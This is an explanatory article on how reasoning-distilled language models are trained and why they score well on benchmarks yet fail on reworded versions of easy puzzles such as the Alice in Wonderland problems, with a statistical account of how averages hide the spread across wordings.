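# Why reasoning-distilled language models score well on average yet fail on reworded versions of easy tasks

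## What is a reasoning-distilled model, and when are two prompts the same task?

A reasoning-distilled model is a language model trained to imitate the written-out reasoning of a stronger one. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that write at length before they answer, and in that text a model may try an approach, check it, drop it and start again. The text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Training a model to produce useful traces from scratch takes a great deal of computing power. It takes far less to have a strong model, the teacher, write many traces and then train a smaller model, the student, on them. This procedure is called distillation.

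Student models do well on exams. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that its smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a math contest for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved 9.3%. Yet when Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave several student models an elementary-school puzzle in versions that differed only in small details, success rates varied strongly between versions. How much this counts against the student models depends on what their training aimed to achieve and whether the versions are really the same task.

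### How a student is made

Building the training set starts with collecting questions. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that publishes its training data, compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. People wrote some of the questions for contests and forums, and language models wrote others. The teacher then answers each question, often several times, with a trace and a final answer. Guha and colleagues found that sampling multiple answers per question, even 16 or more, was an effective way to enlarge a training set. This gives each question more traces but no new wordings.

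The developers may then discard bad traces. DeepSeek sampled several responses per question and kept only the correct ones. It checked answers with fixed rules where possible and otherwise used a second model to compare the response with a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It is unclear how much such filtering matters. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none significantly improved results on their benchmarks.

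The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the student learns to predict the given texts token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, define the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as an average over the training set. With $N$ examples it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

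Here $x_i$ is the question in example $i$, and $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of the teacher's text, which is the trace followed by the answer. The student assigns probability $p_\theta$ to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's previous tokens.

The formula scores wording and arithmetic in the same way. Suppose the problem is: *A bakery sells rolls in bags of 6. Omar buys 3 bags and eats 2 rolls. How many rolls does he have left?* The teacher's trace begins "Each bag has 6 rolls, so 3 bags have 18", and for simplicity each word and number is one token. If the student gives "18" a probability of 0.9, that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.30. If the student favours "which means" and gives "so" a probability of only 0.1, "so" also adds about 2.30, even though the student's arithmetic is correct. The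 final answer gets no special weight. DeepSeek's mathematical training examples average 6,094 tokens, so a five-token answer supplies less than 0.1% of the terms in the sum.

Two things are missing from the formula. The average runs over the $N$ questions in the training set, so if the set contains Omar's rolls with the numbers 6, 3 and 2, no term checks what the student does with 4, 5 and 3, or with the same numbers in another sentence. And every prediction starts from the teacher's text so far, whereas in use the student has to continue its own, mistakes included. Researchers call this second mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the known limits of plain SFT, together with overfitting and limited generalization. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, works differently: the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.)

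A student may still handle a new wording correctly. Neural networks routinely learn more than their loss specifies, and students do solve problems they have not seen before. Yu and colleagues argue that training on long traces forces a model to learn the causal structure of problems instead of relying on surface correlations. That may be true in many cases, but it is a hypothesis about what training does in practice, and the loss formula does not guarantee it. Two students with the same loss could respond quite differently to a reworded question. Some developers evidently consider this a risk, since the same survey describes work that deliberately varies the training prompts to make a model less dependent on particular phrasings.

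### The students that recur in the research

The best-known family is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its six models are built on open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). DeepSeek trained all six on the same 804,745 examples for two to three passes, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It left out reinforcement learning (RL) to show what distillation could do alone, and said that adding RL could raise performance substantially.

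| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |

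DeepSeek reported these scores itself. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Each score is an average over sampled answers, with 64 per problem for AIME and 16 for MATH-500.

According to DeepSeek-AI's appendix on the data, the reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages: a first round of SFT on a few thousand examples, a first round of RL, a second round of SFT and a second round of RL. It sampled the traces from the checkpoint at the end of the first RL round. R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained with RL alone, contributed indirectly, because its outputs, after rewriting, supplied the few thousand examples for the first round of SFT. Two other appendices describe the source differently. One says the traces came from the finished R1, and the other suggests they went back to R1-Zero.

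About 627,000 of the examples are reasoning problems, and mathematics makes up nearly half of the full set. The remaining 178,000 cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, for which DeepSeek used an older model, DeepSeek-V3. Anyone can download the six student models, but the training examples are not public.

Other groups have shown that a student needs little data. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained a model called s1 on 1,000 questions, then had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same questions and trained s1.1-32B on those. With the questions and training procedure unchanged, the new traces made the student significantly better. It scored 94.4% on MATH-500, level with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on about 800 times as many examples. LIMO-32B was trained on around 1,000 hard questions that its makers picked by hand. A thousand examples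 seem too few to teach a model mathematics. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) instead describes distillation on this scale as letting a chat model switch reliably into a reasoning mode.

The OpenThinker models are at the other end of the range. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the team collected DeepSeek-R1's traces on 173,000 questions and trained the first two models, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker-32B, on the 114,000 examples that passed verification. OpenThinker2 followed with a million examples. OpenThinker3-7B starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained on 1.2 million examples from a different teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Guha and colleagues chose QwQ-32B because models trained on its traces did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmarks. They chose each step of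 their recipe by the average score on eight benchmarks. On AIME 2025, which they set aside until the recipe was fixed, OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3%, compared with 38.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### When two prompts are the same task

Two prompts are variations of one task if the same method gives the right answer to both, the method takes the same number of equally hard steps in both, and a competent reader would interpret both questions the same way. The right answers may differ. Researchers can conveniently produce variations from a template, which is a problem text with slots. Omar's problem becomes "bags of *a*, buys *b* bags, eats *c* rolls", and the answer is always *a* × *b* − *c*. The researchers then sample many responses to each variation and record the correct response rate, the share that end in the right answer. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the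 task should have nearly the same rate on every variation.

Researchers change prompts in several ways, and it pays to keep five of them apart. The original problem has the answer 16.

| Kind of change | Omar's problem after the change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | A bakery sells rolls in bags of 4. Omar buys 5 bags and eats 3 rolls. How many rolls does he have left? | 17 |
| Paraphrase | Omar buys 3 bags of rolls, 6 to a bag. How many remain once he has eaten 2? | 16 |
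| New story or names | A florist sells tulips in bunches of 6. Lena buys 3 bunches and throws away 2 tulips. How many tulips does she have left? | 16 |
| New format or instruction | The original text, then: "Think carefully and write the result after the word Answer." | 16 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original text, with "The bakery opens at 7" after the first sentence. | 16 |

Each of these changes can go wrong. New numbers can make the story impossible, as when Omar eats 20 rolls out of 18. A careless paraphrase, such as "eats 2 from each bag", can turn the question into a different problem. An instruction to print only the final number leaves no room for working, so it may make the problem harder for a model that relies on working. Nezhurina and colleagues use such a prompt, but as a control alongside others that let the model write at any length.

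The irrelevant sentence is the most debatable of the five, because it adds a number, 7, and recognising that number as useless could be called an extra step. That step is tiny for a reader who sees at once that opening hours have nothing to do with the count. A sentence such as "two of the rolls are smaller than the others" is harder to dismiss, because a reader might wonder whether small rolls count.

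Published test sets do not always change one thing at a time. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, prints four variations of a puzzle about brothers and sisters and describes them as differing in their numbers. Two of the four also mention the sisters before the brothers, and two contain a "1" and so a singular noun. All four still satisfy the definition, but if a model succeeds on one and fails on another, the numbers alone may not be responsible.

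Making a problem harder is different from rewording it. If Omar then gives half of the remaining rolls to his sister, the answer is 8 and the solution takes three steps instead of two. Any solver may do worse on longer problems, so a lower score there is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) build a test on this distinction in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, using puzzles about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They argue that real reasoning should stay accurate when a puzzle changes in ways that preserve its meaning, and should lose accuracy only when the puzzle's structure becomes more difficult.

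Large numbers are a borderline case. If each crate holds 6,847 rolls and Omar buys 398 crates, the template is unchanged, and multiplying and then subtracting 2 gives 2,725,104. But 6 × 3 is a single entry in the multiplication table, while 6,847 × 398 takes twelve such products on paper, plus carrying and adding. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives the example of a model that reliably multiplies two 6-digit numbers but fails on two 7-digit ones. Because the algorithm is the same in both cases, Ai2 treats the failure as a limit on long chains of steps. By the second condition above, large numbers make the task harder, even though the story's wording is the same. Nezhurina and colleagues avoid the question by using no number above 7 in their template.

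Counting the steps in a solution gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether a model succeeds, since anyone can count them before a model has seen the prompt. If "harder" meant only "the model fails here", every failure would prove that the prompt was not a variation of the same task, and no model could ever turn out to be sensitive to wording. Still, a student who fails with 4, 5 and 3 but succeeds with 6, 3 and 2 may find the first version harder, and human impressions of difficulty are an imperfect guide to which problems models get wrong. DeepSeek-AI noticed that R1-Zero occasionally did slightly better on MATH problems that people had rated as harder than it did on the easiest ones, though it attributed this partly to the small number of easy problems.

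## What happens when only small details of an easy problem change?

Nezhurina and colleagues call their puzzle Alice in Wonderland, or AIW. It begins "Alice has *N* brothers and she also has *M* sisters", and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" Each brother has Alice and her *M* sisters as sisters, so the answer is *M* + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. A solver only has to assume that all the children have the same parents.

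The researchers first gave four variations of this puzzle to conventional language models, which have no special training to write long reasoning traces. In one variation, Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, so the answer is 5. In another, she has 4 brothers and 1 sister, so the answer is 2. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, attempted each version 60 times. It almost never solved the one with 4 sisters and almost always solved the one with 4 brothers, even though the two prompts have the same digits in the same order and differ only in that the words for the siblings are swapped.

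A badly chosen instruction can hurt a model's performance, so the researchers tried three main types with the puzzles. The standard type asks for a solution and a final answer on a marked line. The thinking type also tells the model to think carefully and check its work, and one version adds the words "step by step". The restricted type forbids all text except the answer. GPT-4's correct response rate fluctuated between variations of the puzzles under all three types. Its average was higher with the thinking type than with the standard type, so the researchers used the thinking type in most of their later tests.

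They collected at least 30 responses for each combination of model, variation and instruction. The average correct response rate, taken over the variations and the instructions that allow reasoning, was 0.589 for GPT-4o, 0.507 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 0.480 for GPT-4. Most other models scored well below 0.4, and some never gave a right answer.

When Alice had 4 sisters, the most common wrong answer was 4, which leaves out Alice herself. In one published response, Claude 3 Opus wrote that the brother has as many sisters as Alice does, and that a second check had found no mistakes. A majority vote over many samples would not have helped, because 4 was the most common answer overall, even for GPT-4o. In the 2024 version of the study, Nezhurina and colleagues also asked models to reconsider their wrong solutions, but this did not help either.

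### Can the models carry out the separate steps?

A model might fail this puzzle for uninteresting reasons, such as misreading the family relations or adding badly. Nezhurina and colleagues checked for this with three control problems that keep the opening sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters but change the question.

| Control question | Right answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Seeing that Alice and her sisters share the same brothers |
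| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Adding the two given numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Inferring from "she" that Alice is a girl, and counting her |

The researchers chose the numbers so that the correct answers to each control are 7, 3, 5 and 2, as in the original puzzle. A model that has trouble producing a particular number would therefore have the same trouble in the control and the original.

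The controls were run on conventional models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 60 attempts per variation. Even models that almost never solved the original puzzle did well, and the large differences between variations mostly disappeared. These models could evidently read the opening sentence, handle the family relations and add small numbers. The one additional step in the original puzzle is to take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters.

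The question about girls comes closest to the original, because it has the same answer and also requires counting Alice. But all four of its variations name the sisters first, while two of the original's four name the brothers first, so this control can't show whether the order affects a model's answers. The other two controls mix the order, and models did well on those, so this gap is probably minor for the models tested.

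The evidence from NuminaMath-7B is less clear. This mathematics model won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, yet it was almost never right on the original AIW puzzle, in 100 attempts per variation. It did much better on the controls, with some success rates close to 1, and Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that its basic operations are intact. On the question about girls, however, its success rates still varied strongly between variations. The model apparently could not reliably count Alice among the girls, which the original puzzle requires.

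The study reports no controls for reasoning-distilled models. The best evidence that these models can do the separate steps is their success on other variations of the same puzzle. A model that answers one variation correctly nearly every time can presumably read the story and add 1, unless a shortcut happens to give the right number in that variation.

### How the students scored

By the time the researchers turned to reasoning models, the original puzzle had been public since 2024, and their own fine-tuning experiment had shown that training on it can raise a model's success rate from near 0 to near 1. They therefore switched to newer problems, mainly one called AIW Friends, in which Alice has male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. An extra sentence removes a possible ambiguity: "All mentioned persons are friends with each other and have no other friends aside." The question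 is "How many female friends does male friend of Alice have?"

Suppose Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends. Each man is friends with the 6 women and with Alice, so the answer is 7. In general, the answer is the number of Alice's female friends plus one, and the number of men is again irrelevant.

AIW Friends has six variations. The researchers gave the models the thinking instruction with "step by step" and let them write up to 32,000 or 43,000 tokens, depending on the model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. The table shows the models' scores on AIW Friends and three standard benchmarks, all on a scale from 0 to 1. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

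| Model | AIW Friends | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.588 | 0.973 | 0.798 | 0.715 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.537 | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| o1-mini | 0.529 | 0.900 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.150 | 0.891 | 0.417 | 0.490 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.107 | 0.928 | 0.555 | 0.491 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.070 | 0.900 | 0.690 | 0.537 |
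| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.003 | 0.943 | 0.726 | 0.621 |

Six of the models are students, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini are included for comparison. A high score on MATH-500 doesn't guarantee a high score on Friends. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves 93% of the MATH-500 competition problems but about 11% of the Friends puzzles. The model with the lowest MATH-500 score, s1.1-32B, does best on Friends, ahead even of DeepSeek-R1, whose traces it was trained on.

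Small differences in the benchmark columns mean little, because different groups get different scores for the same model. When Guha and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B themselves, they got 0.880 on MATH-500 and only 0.332 on GPQA Diamond. Differences this large could easily reorder the models on MATH-500, where all eight score between 0.890 and 0.973, but they could not explain the gap between 0.698 and 0.003 on Friends.

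Nezhurina and colleagues take the table as evidence that standard benchmarks are unsuitable for detecting this kind of failure. That seems right for MATH-500, but GPQA Diamond predicts scores on Friends rather better than they suggest. Of the five models that score 0.600 or more on GPQA Diamond, all but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceed 0.5 on Friends. The three that score lower all get 0.150 or less on Friends. A hard science exam may thus give some idea of a model's average on an easy puzzle, at least among these eight models, but it doesn't show which variations the model gets wrong.

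Training on reasoning traces clearly helped with these puzzles, even if it left the students unreliable. On the average of Friends and two harder AIW problems, most of the larger students scored between 0.3 and 0.6. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, scored below 0.2. Students with 32 billion parameters outperformed conventional models more than ten times their size.

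### A second measurement of the same puzzle

Guha and colleagues repeated the Friends test in an appendix to their work on training data. They sampled 100 responses per variation at a temperature of 0.1, with a limit of 30,720 tokens. OpenThinker-32B was right nearly every time when Alice had 2 female and 4 male friends, or 4 female friends and 1 male friend. It was almost never right when she had 6 female and 3 male friends, a drop too large to be due to chance with 100 samples per variation.

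Scores also fluctuated for other student models, including s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, and for models with additional reinforcement learning. The smaller OpenThinker3-7B did worse overall. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, though Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that the training data for closed models like these included similar problems. All the models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier.

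The OpenThoughts paper is not an independent replication of the AIW study. It uses the same prompts and procedure, and two of the AIW study's four authors also worked on it. The repetition makes a one-off mistake less likely, but any flaw in the prompts would affect both measurements.

### The six variations by hand

A wrong method can give the right number. The following table shows the results of applying four wrong methods to the published prompts, with right answers in bold. These results are only arithmetic and don't show that any model uses these methods.

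| Variation | Alice's friends, in the order of the text | Right answer | Leave Alice out | Add both numbers | First number plus one | Second number plus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 male, 6 female | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | **7** |
| 2 | 2 female, 4 male | 3 | 2 | 6 | **3** | 5 |
| 3 | 4 female, 1 male | 5 | 4 | **5** | **5** | 2 |
| 4 | 4 male, 1 female | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **2** |
| 5 | 2 male, 3 female | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **4** |
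| 6 | 5 female, 3 male | 6 | 5 | 8 | **6** | 4 |

Adding the two numbers gives the right answer only in variation 3. The sum is the total number of friends, male and female, that a male friend of Alice has, because he is friends with Alice and with all of her friends except himself. In variation 3 he is the only man, so all his friends are women and the sum is also the number of female friends he has. A solver that overlooked the word "female" would therefore get variation 3 right and the other five wrong.

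The prompts name the female friends first in variations 2, 3 and 6 and the male friends first in variations 1, 4 and 5. Adding 1 to the first number therefore gives the right answer only in variations 2, 3 and 6. A student that had learned this rule would get those three variations right and the other three wrong.

OpenThinker-32B's successes on variations 2 and 3 and its failure on variation 1 fit this method. They also fit a student that has trouble with larger numbers, since variation 1 has the largest answer of the six. The design can't separate these explanations, because whenever the order of men and women changes, their numbers change too. A prompt that lists "6 female friends" before "3 male friends" would allow a direct comparison with variation 1.

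The results from the original puzzle suggest that, if order matters, the same order can help one model and hurt another. GPT-4 failed when the text mentioned Alice's 4 sisters before her 1 brother, while OpenThinker-32B succeeded when the text mentioned her 4 female friends before her 1 male friend. However, the two puzzles also differ in other ways.

### Problems in which only a number changes

Two harder AIW problems avoid the confusion between number and order. In Colleague Circles, Alice has 3 male and *M* female colleagues, and everyone in her circle works with everyone else in it. One of the women, Matilda, also belongs to a second circle, Bob's, with one other woman. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. She has Alice, the *M* − 1 other women in Alice's circle and the other woman in Bob's circle, which makes *M* + 1 again.

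The six variations differ only in *M*, and the order of the sentences stays fixed. o3-mini, one of the steadiest models on Friends, was right more than 90% of the time with *M* = 1 and less than 10% of the time with *M* = 6. The larger students showed a very similar pattern. The *M* = 1 variation is perhaps a little easier because Alice's circle contains no other women for Matilda to count, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

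The other problem, AIW Plus, gives the cleanest comparison for a student model. It asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. In variation 6, Alice has 1 sister and 1 brother. Her mother has a sister with no children and 6 nephews and nieces, and her father has a brother with 1 daughter and 5 nephews and nieces. Variation 4 is identical except that Alice has 3 brothers.

| Step | With 1 brother | With 3 brothers |
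|---|---|---|
| Alice and her siblings | 3 | 5 |
| Cousins on the mother's side | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Cousins on the father's side | 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 |
| All cousins | 6 | 2 |

Nezhurina and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-70B almost always answered correctly when the problem had 1 brother, but did so less than 40% of the time when it had 3 brothers. Both versions have the same sentence order, relatives and solution steps, so changing one number, and the plural it requires, was enough to make the distilled model unreliable.

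The failure on the version with 3 brothers could have a cause unrelated to wording. In that version, the subtraction 5 − 5 leaves zero, which means that the father's sisters have no children, and a solver might take that for a mistake and start over. The two versions still count as the same task under the definition of a variation used here, because they have the same number of steps and each step is a one-digit calculation. Replacing the 5 nephews and nieces with 7 in both versions would remove the zero and test this explanation.

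AIW Plus is also harder than the original puzzle. The researchers deliberately included several kinds of relatives, some of them irrelevant, though they consider it far below olympiad level. The sentence "She also has 1 sister" comes right after a mention of the mother's brothers, so "she" could refer to either the mother or Alice. This ambiguity is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference on its own, but it may make some traces fragile in both.

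Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of diversity among their problems as a key limitation. All the problems are about Alice and ask the solver to count people from someone else's point of view. A student model might be weak at this kind of counting but reliable on other easy tasks. The AIW results show that students with high benchmark scores can have large differences in accuracy between variations of a problem, but finding out how common these differences are would require testing other kinds of problems.

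### The student that almost always fails

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 0.003 on Friends, or about one right answer in 330. If the researchers sampled each of the six variations equally often, its success rate on any one of them can't have been above 0.018. The model fails on all six, so its result is no evidence that small changes matter.

Size doesn't explain the failure, since s1.1-32B is just as large, also comes from the Qwen2.5 family and scores 0.698. DeepSeek's training examples don't explain it on their own, because R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained on the same set and scores 0.537. Even R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model trained on the same examples, scores higher, at 0.107.

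The starting model may have affected the scores. s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B both began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek began with Qwen2.5-32B, which lacks that training. Of the four DeepSeek students in the Friends table, R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the only one that started from an instruction-trained model and the only one that scores above 0.150. It is also by far the largest, so four models aren't enough to separate the effect of instruction training from that of size.

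The student could score almost zero on every variation in two ways. It might reason fluently but make the same mistake each time. For instance, leaving Alice out gives a wrong answer in all six variations, and conventional models typically made this mistake on the original puzzle. Or the student might fail to give a readable answer. At a temperature of 0.1, a long trace can get stuck repeating itself until it reaches the token limit, and a program that looks for a marked answer line would then find nothing.

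Nezhurina and colleagues write that all the models they tested followed the answer format and gave responses that were easy to parse. They also ran controls without the format instruction. This makes a formatting problem less likely, but they don't report how many of each model's responses broke off early or lacked an answer. Neither they nor Guha and colleagues explain the result. Both groups only call this student the sole exception among the larger reasoning models.

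The student's scores on the individual problems would help show whether its output is faulty or it misunderstands the Friends puzzle. A fault in its output would probably lower its scores on Friends, AIW Plus and Colleague Circles, whereas a misunderstanding of Friends might lower only that score. The student's average over the three problems is below the 0.3 reached by the other large students, but Friends adds almost nothing to that average. If each problem counts equally, the student could still average up to 45% on the other two.

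The researchers say they have released all the responses they collected, so anyone can count how many of this student's traces hit the token limit, how many lack an answer line and how many end with the number of Alice's female friends. Until someone publishes these counts, the 0.003 is a poor basis for conclusions about distillation. The case that small changes matter is stronger without it, because OpenThinker-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B both solved some versions of a puzzle almost every time but often or nearly always failed another version.

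## How can a good average hide failures on particular wordings?

Suppose a researcher gives two models six versions of the same puzzle, repeating each version enough times to know exactly how often each model answers it correctly.

| | Var. 1 | Var. 2 | Var. 3 | Var. 4 | Var. 5 | Var. 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

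Models A and B are both invented. Model A is equally unreliable on all six variations, while model B behaves much like the student models that solved some versions of an AIW puzzle almost every time and failed others. Asking A the same question a few times will probably produce at least one right answer, but B answers variations 5 and 6 wrong every time.

If a test picks a variation at random and takes one answer, either model has a 60% chance of being right. A researcher who records only "right" or "wrong" can't tell A from B, no matter how many times the test is repeated this way.

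The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, makes the difference visible. Let $X$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_v$ be the correct response rate on variation $v$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_v(1-p_v)\right]}_{\text{within variations}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_v)}_{\text{between variations}}$$

The first term is the randomness that remains when the wording is fixed, and the second comes from differences between wordings. Their sum is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models.

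All of A's variance lies within variations, because its six rates are equal. For B, only variation 4 has any variance within it, so the first term is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. Three of B's rates are 0.4 above the average and two are 0.6 below it, so the second term is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 6 = 0.20. The standard deviation of B's rates is the square root of 0.20, or about 0.447.

Two answers per variation are enough to start telling the models apart. One answer will be right and the other wrong 48% of the time for A, but only 8% of the time for B. Agreement between repeated answers doesn't prove that wording matters, though. On a benchmark with one wording per problem, a model's answers would also agree if it always solved 60% of the problems and never solved the rest. To show that wording matters, a researcher has to compare several wordings of the same problem.

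### Why a benchmark score looks steady

Suppose a model has B's pattern on every item of a 500-item benchmark, and the benchmark's makers picked one wording of each item at random. Each item's rate then varies with the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.447. Easy and hard wordings mostly cancel out over many items, so the error in the average is only 0.447 / √500, or 0.02. The model will score close to 60% even though it always fails a third of the possible wordings of every item. With 30 items, as in AIME, the error is about 0.08.

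Rerunning the benchmark won't reveal the problem either, because the wordings stay the same. The table shows the standard deviation in the score due to each source of variation, with one answer per item.

| Source of error | 500 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs, model A | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| Repeat runs, model B | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Luck of the wording, model B | 0.020 | 0.082 |

Model B looks steadier than A on repeat runs because most of its answers never change. Taking more samples makes B look steadier still, but doesn't reduce the effect of wording. With 64 answers per problem, as in DeepSeek's AIME tests, B's score would move by only about 0.005 from run to run, while the choice of wording would still move it by 0.08.

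In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a newer training method, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that a single answer changing between right and wrong moves the score on a 30-question test by more than three points. They ask for averages over several samples and random seeds, with confidence intervals. This helps with sampling noise, but it doesn't reveal failures on other wordings, because every sample for a question uses the same prompt.

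The luck also cancels only if it is independent from item to item, and it may well not be. If a student does well on the usual phrasing of contest problems, nearly every item in a contest benchmark has a favourable wording, and the score will be too high on every run. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the luck on any two items would raise the error over 500 items from 0.02 to 0.14, and adding more items of the same sort would hardly reduce it.

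When a test uses a single puzzle, errors from the choice of wordings can't average out across other items. Suppose a researcher takes 100 samples on each of six variations, drawn from a template on which the model's rates vary as much as B's. The average has a sampling error of only about 0.008. But the six wordings are a small sample of the possible ones, which adds an error of 0.447 / √6, or about 0.18. This is larger than the 0.11 by which s1.1-32B beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIW Friends. Another six variations could put DeepSeek-R1 ahead, unless both models fail on the same ones.

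### Why majority voting helps one model more than the other

A common remedy for unreliable answers is to sample many and keep the most frequent one. This works well for model A because its rate of 0.6 is above one half, so the right answer will usually win even if all the wrong answers agree. The chance of a correct majority is about 0.68 with 5 answers, 0.85 with 25 and 0.98 with 101. If the wrong answers are scattered over several numbers, voting needs fewer samples and can work when the rate is below one half. For example, a right answer with 40% of the votes beats four wrong ones with 15% each.

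Voting can improve model B's results only on variation 4. It can't select a right answer that the model never gives, so B's average rises from 0.6 to at most 4/6, or 0.67, while A's approaches 1.

In real tests, models often solve a failed variation slightly more than 0% of the time, and the effect of voting then depends on whether their wrong answers agree. If a model is right 10% of the time and gives the same wrong number otherwise, a vote over five answers is right less than 1% of the time. Conventional models' wrong answers clustered in this way on the AIW version with 4 sisters. On the version with 1 sister, however, Nezhurina and colleagues found that the right answer, 2, was the most common one for GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For these three models, voting would have raised the success rate on the 1-sister version and lowered it on the 4-sister version, widening the gap between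 the two.

The study doesn't plot such counts for reasoning-distilled models. Their wrong answers might vary more, because long traces have more steps where an error can occur, or they might cluster on the number that leaves Alice out.

A low sampling temperature can widen the spread in a similar way. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to about 0.98 and 0.02. So if one wording moderately favors the right token at a decisive step and another moderately favors the wrong one, their success rates could be near 1 and near 0. Nezhurina and colleagues used this temperature, but they report that the main pattern held in control runs with other settings.

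### Measures that expose the spread

Several measures go beyond the average, and they don't all favour the same model.

| Measure | How to compute it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-variation score | Lowest of the six rates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Strict score | Chance of six right answers, with one answer per variation | 0.047 | 0 |
| Spread between variations | Standard deviation of the six rates | 0 | 0.447 |
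| G-Pass@16, all right | Chance of 16 right answers to one variation, averaged over the six | 0.0003 | 0.5 |

The worst-variation score is the easiest to interpret, but it doesn't show how many variations fail. A model that always succeeds on five variations and always fails on the sixth gets the same score as B. The score is also biased downwards when samples are few, because the lowest of six noisy estimates is usually too low. With 30 samples per variation, the fewest used in the AIW study, model A's worst measured rate would average about 0.49 instead of 0.6. With 10 samples, it would average about 0.40.

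*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) uses the strict score as its main measure for contest problems with changed numbers. The researchers make up to five variants of each problem and collect several answers to each variant. A program repeatedly draws one answer per variant and gives credit only if all the drawn answers are right. The researchers also compute a loose score, the ordinary average over the variants.

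A model can have a low strict score without being sensitive to the numbers. If its success rate is 0.6 on each of five variants, its loose score is 0.6 but its strict score is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The large drops from original to strict scores that Yao and colleagues report therefore reflect both sensitivity to the numbers and randomness.

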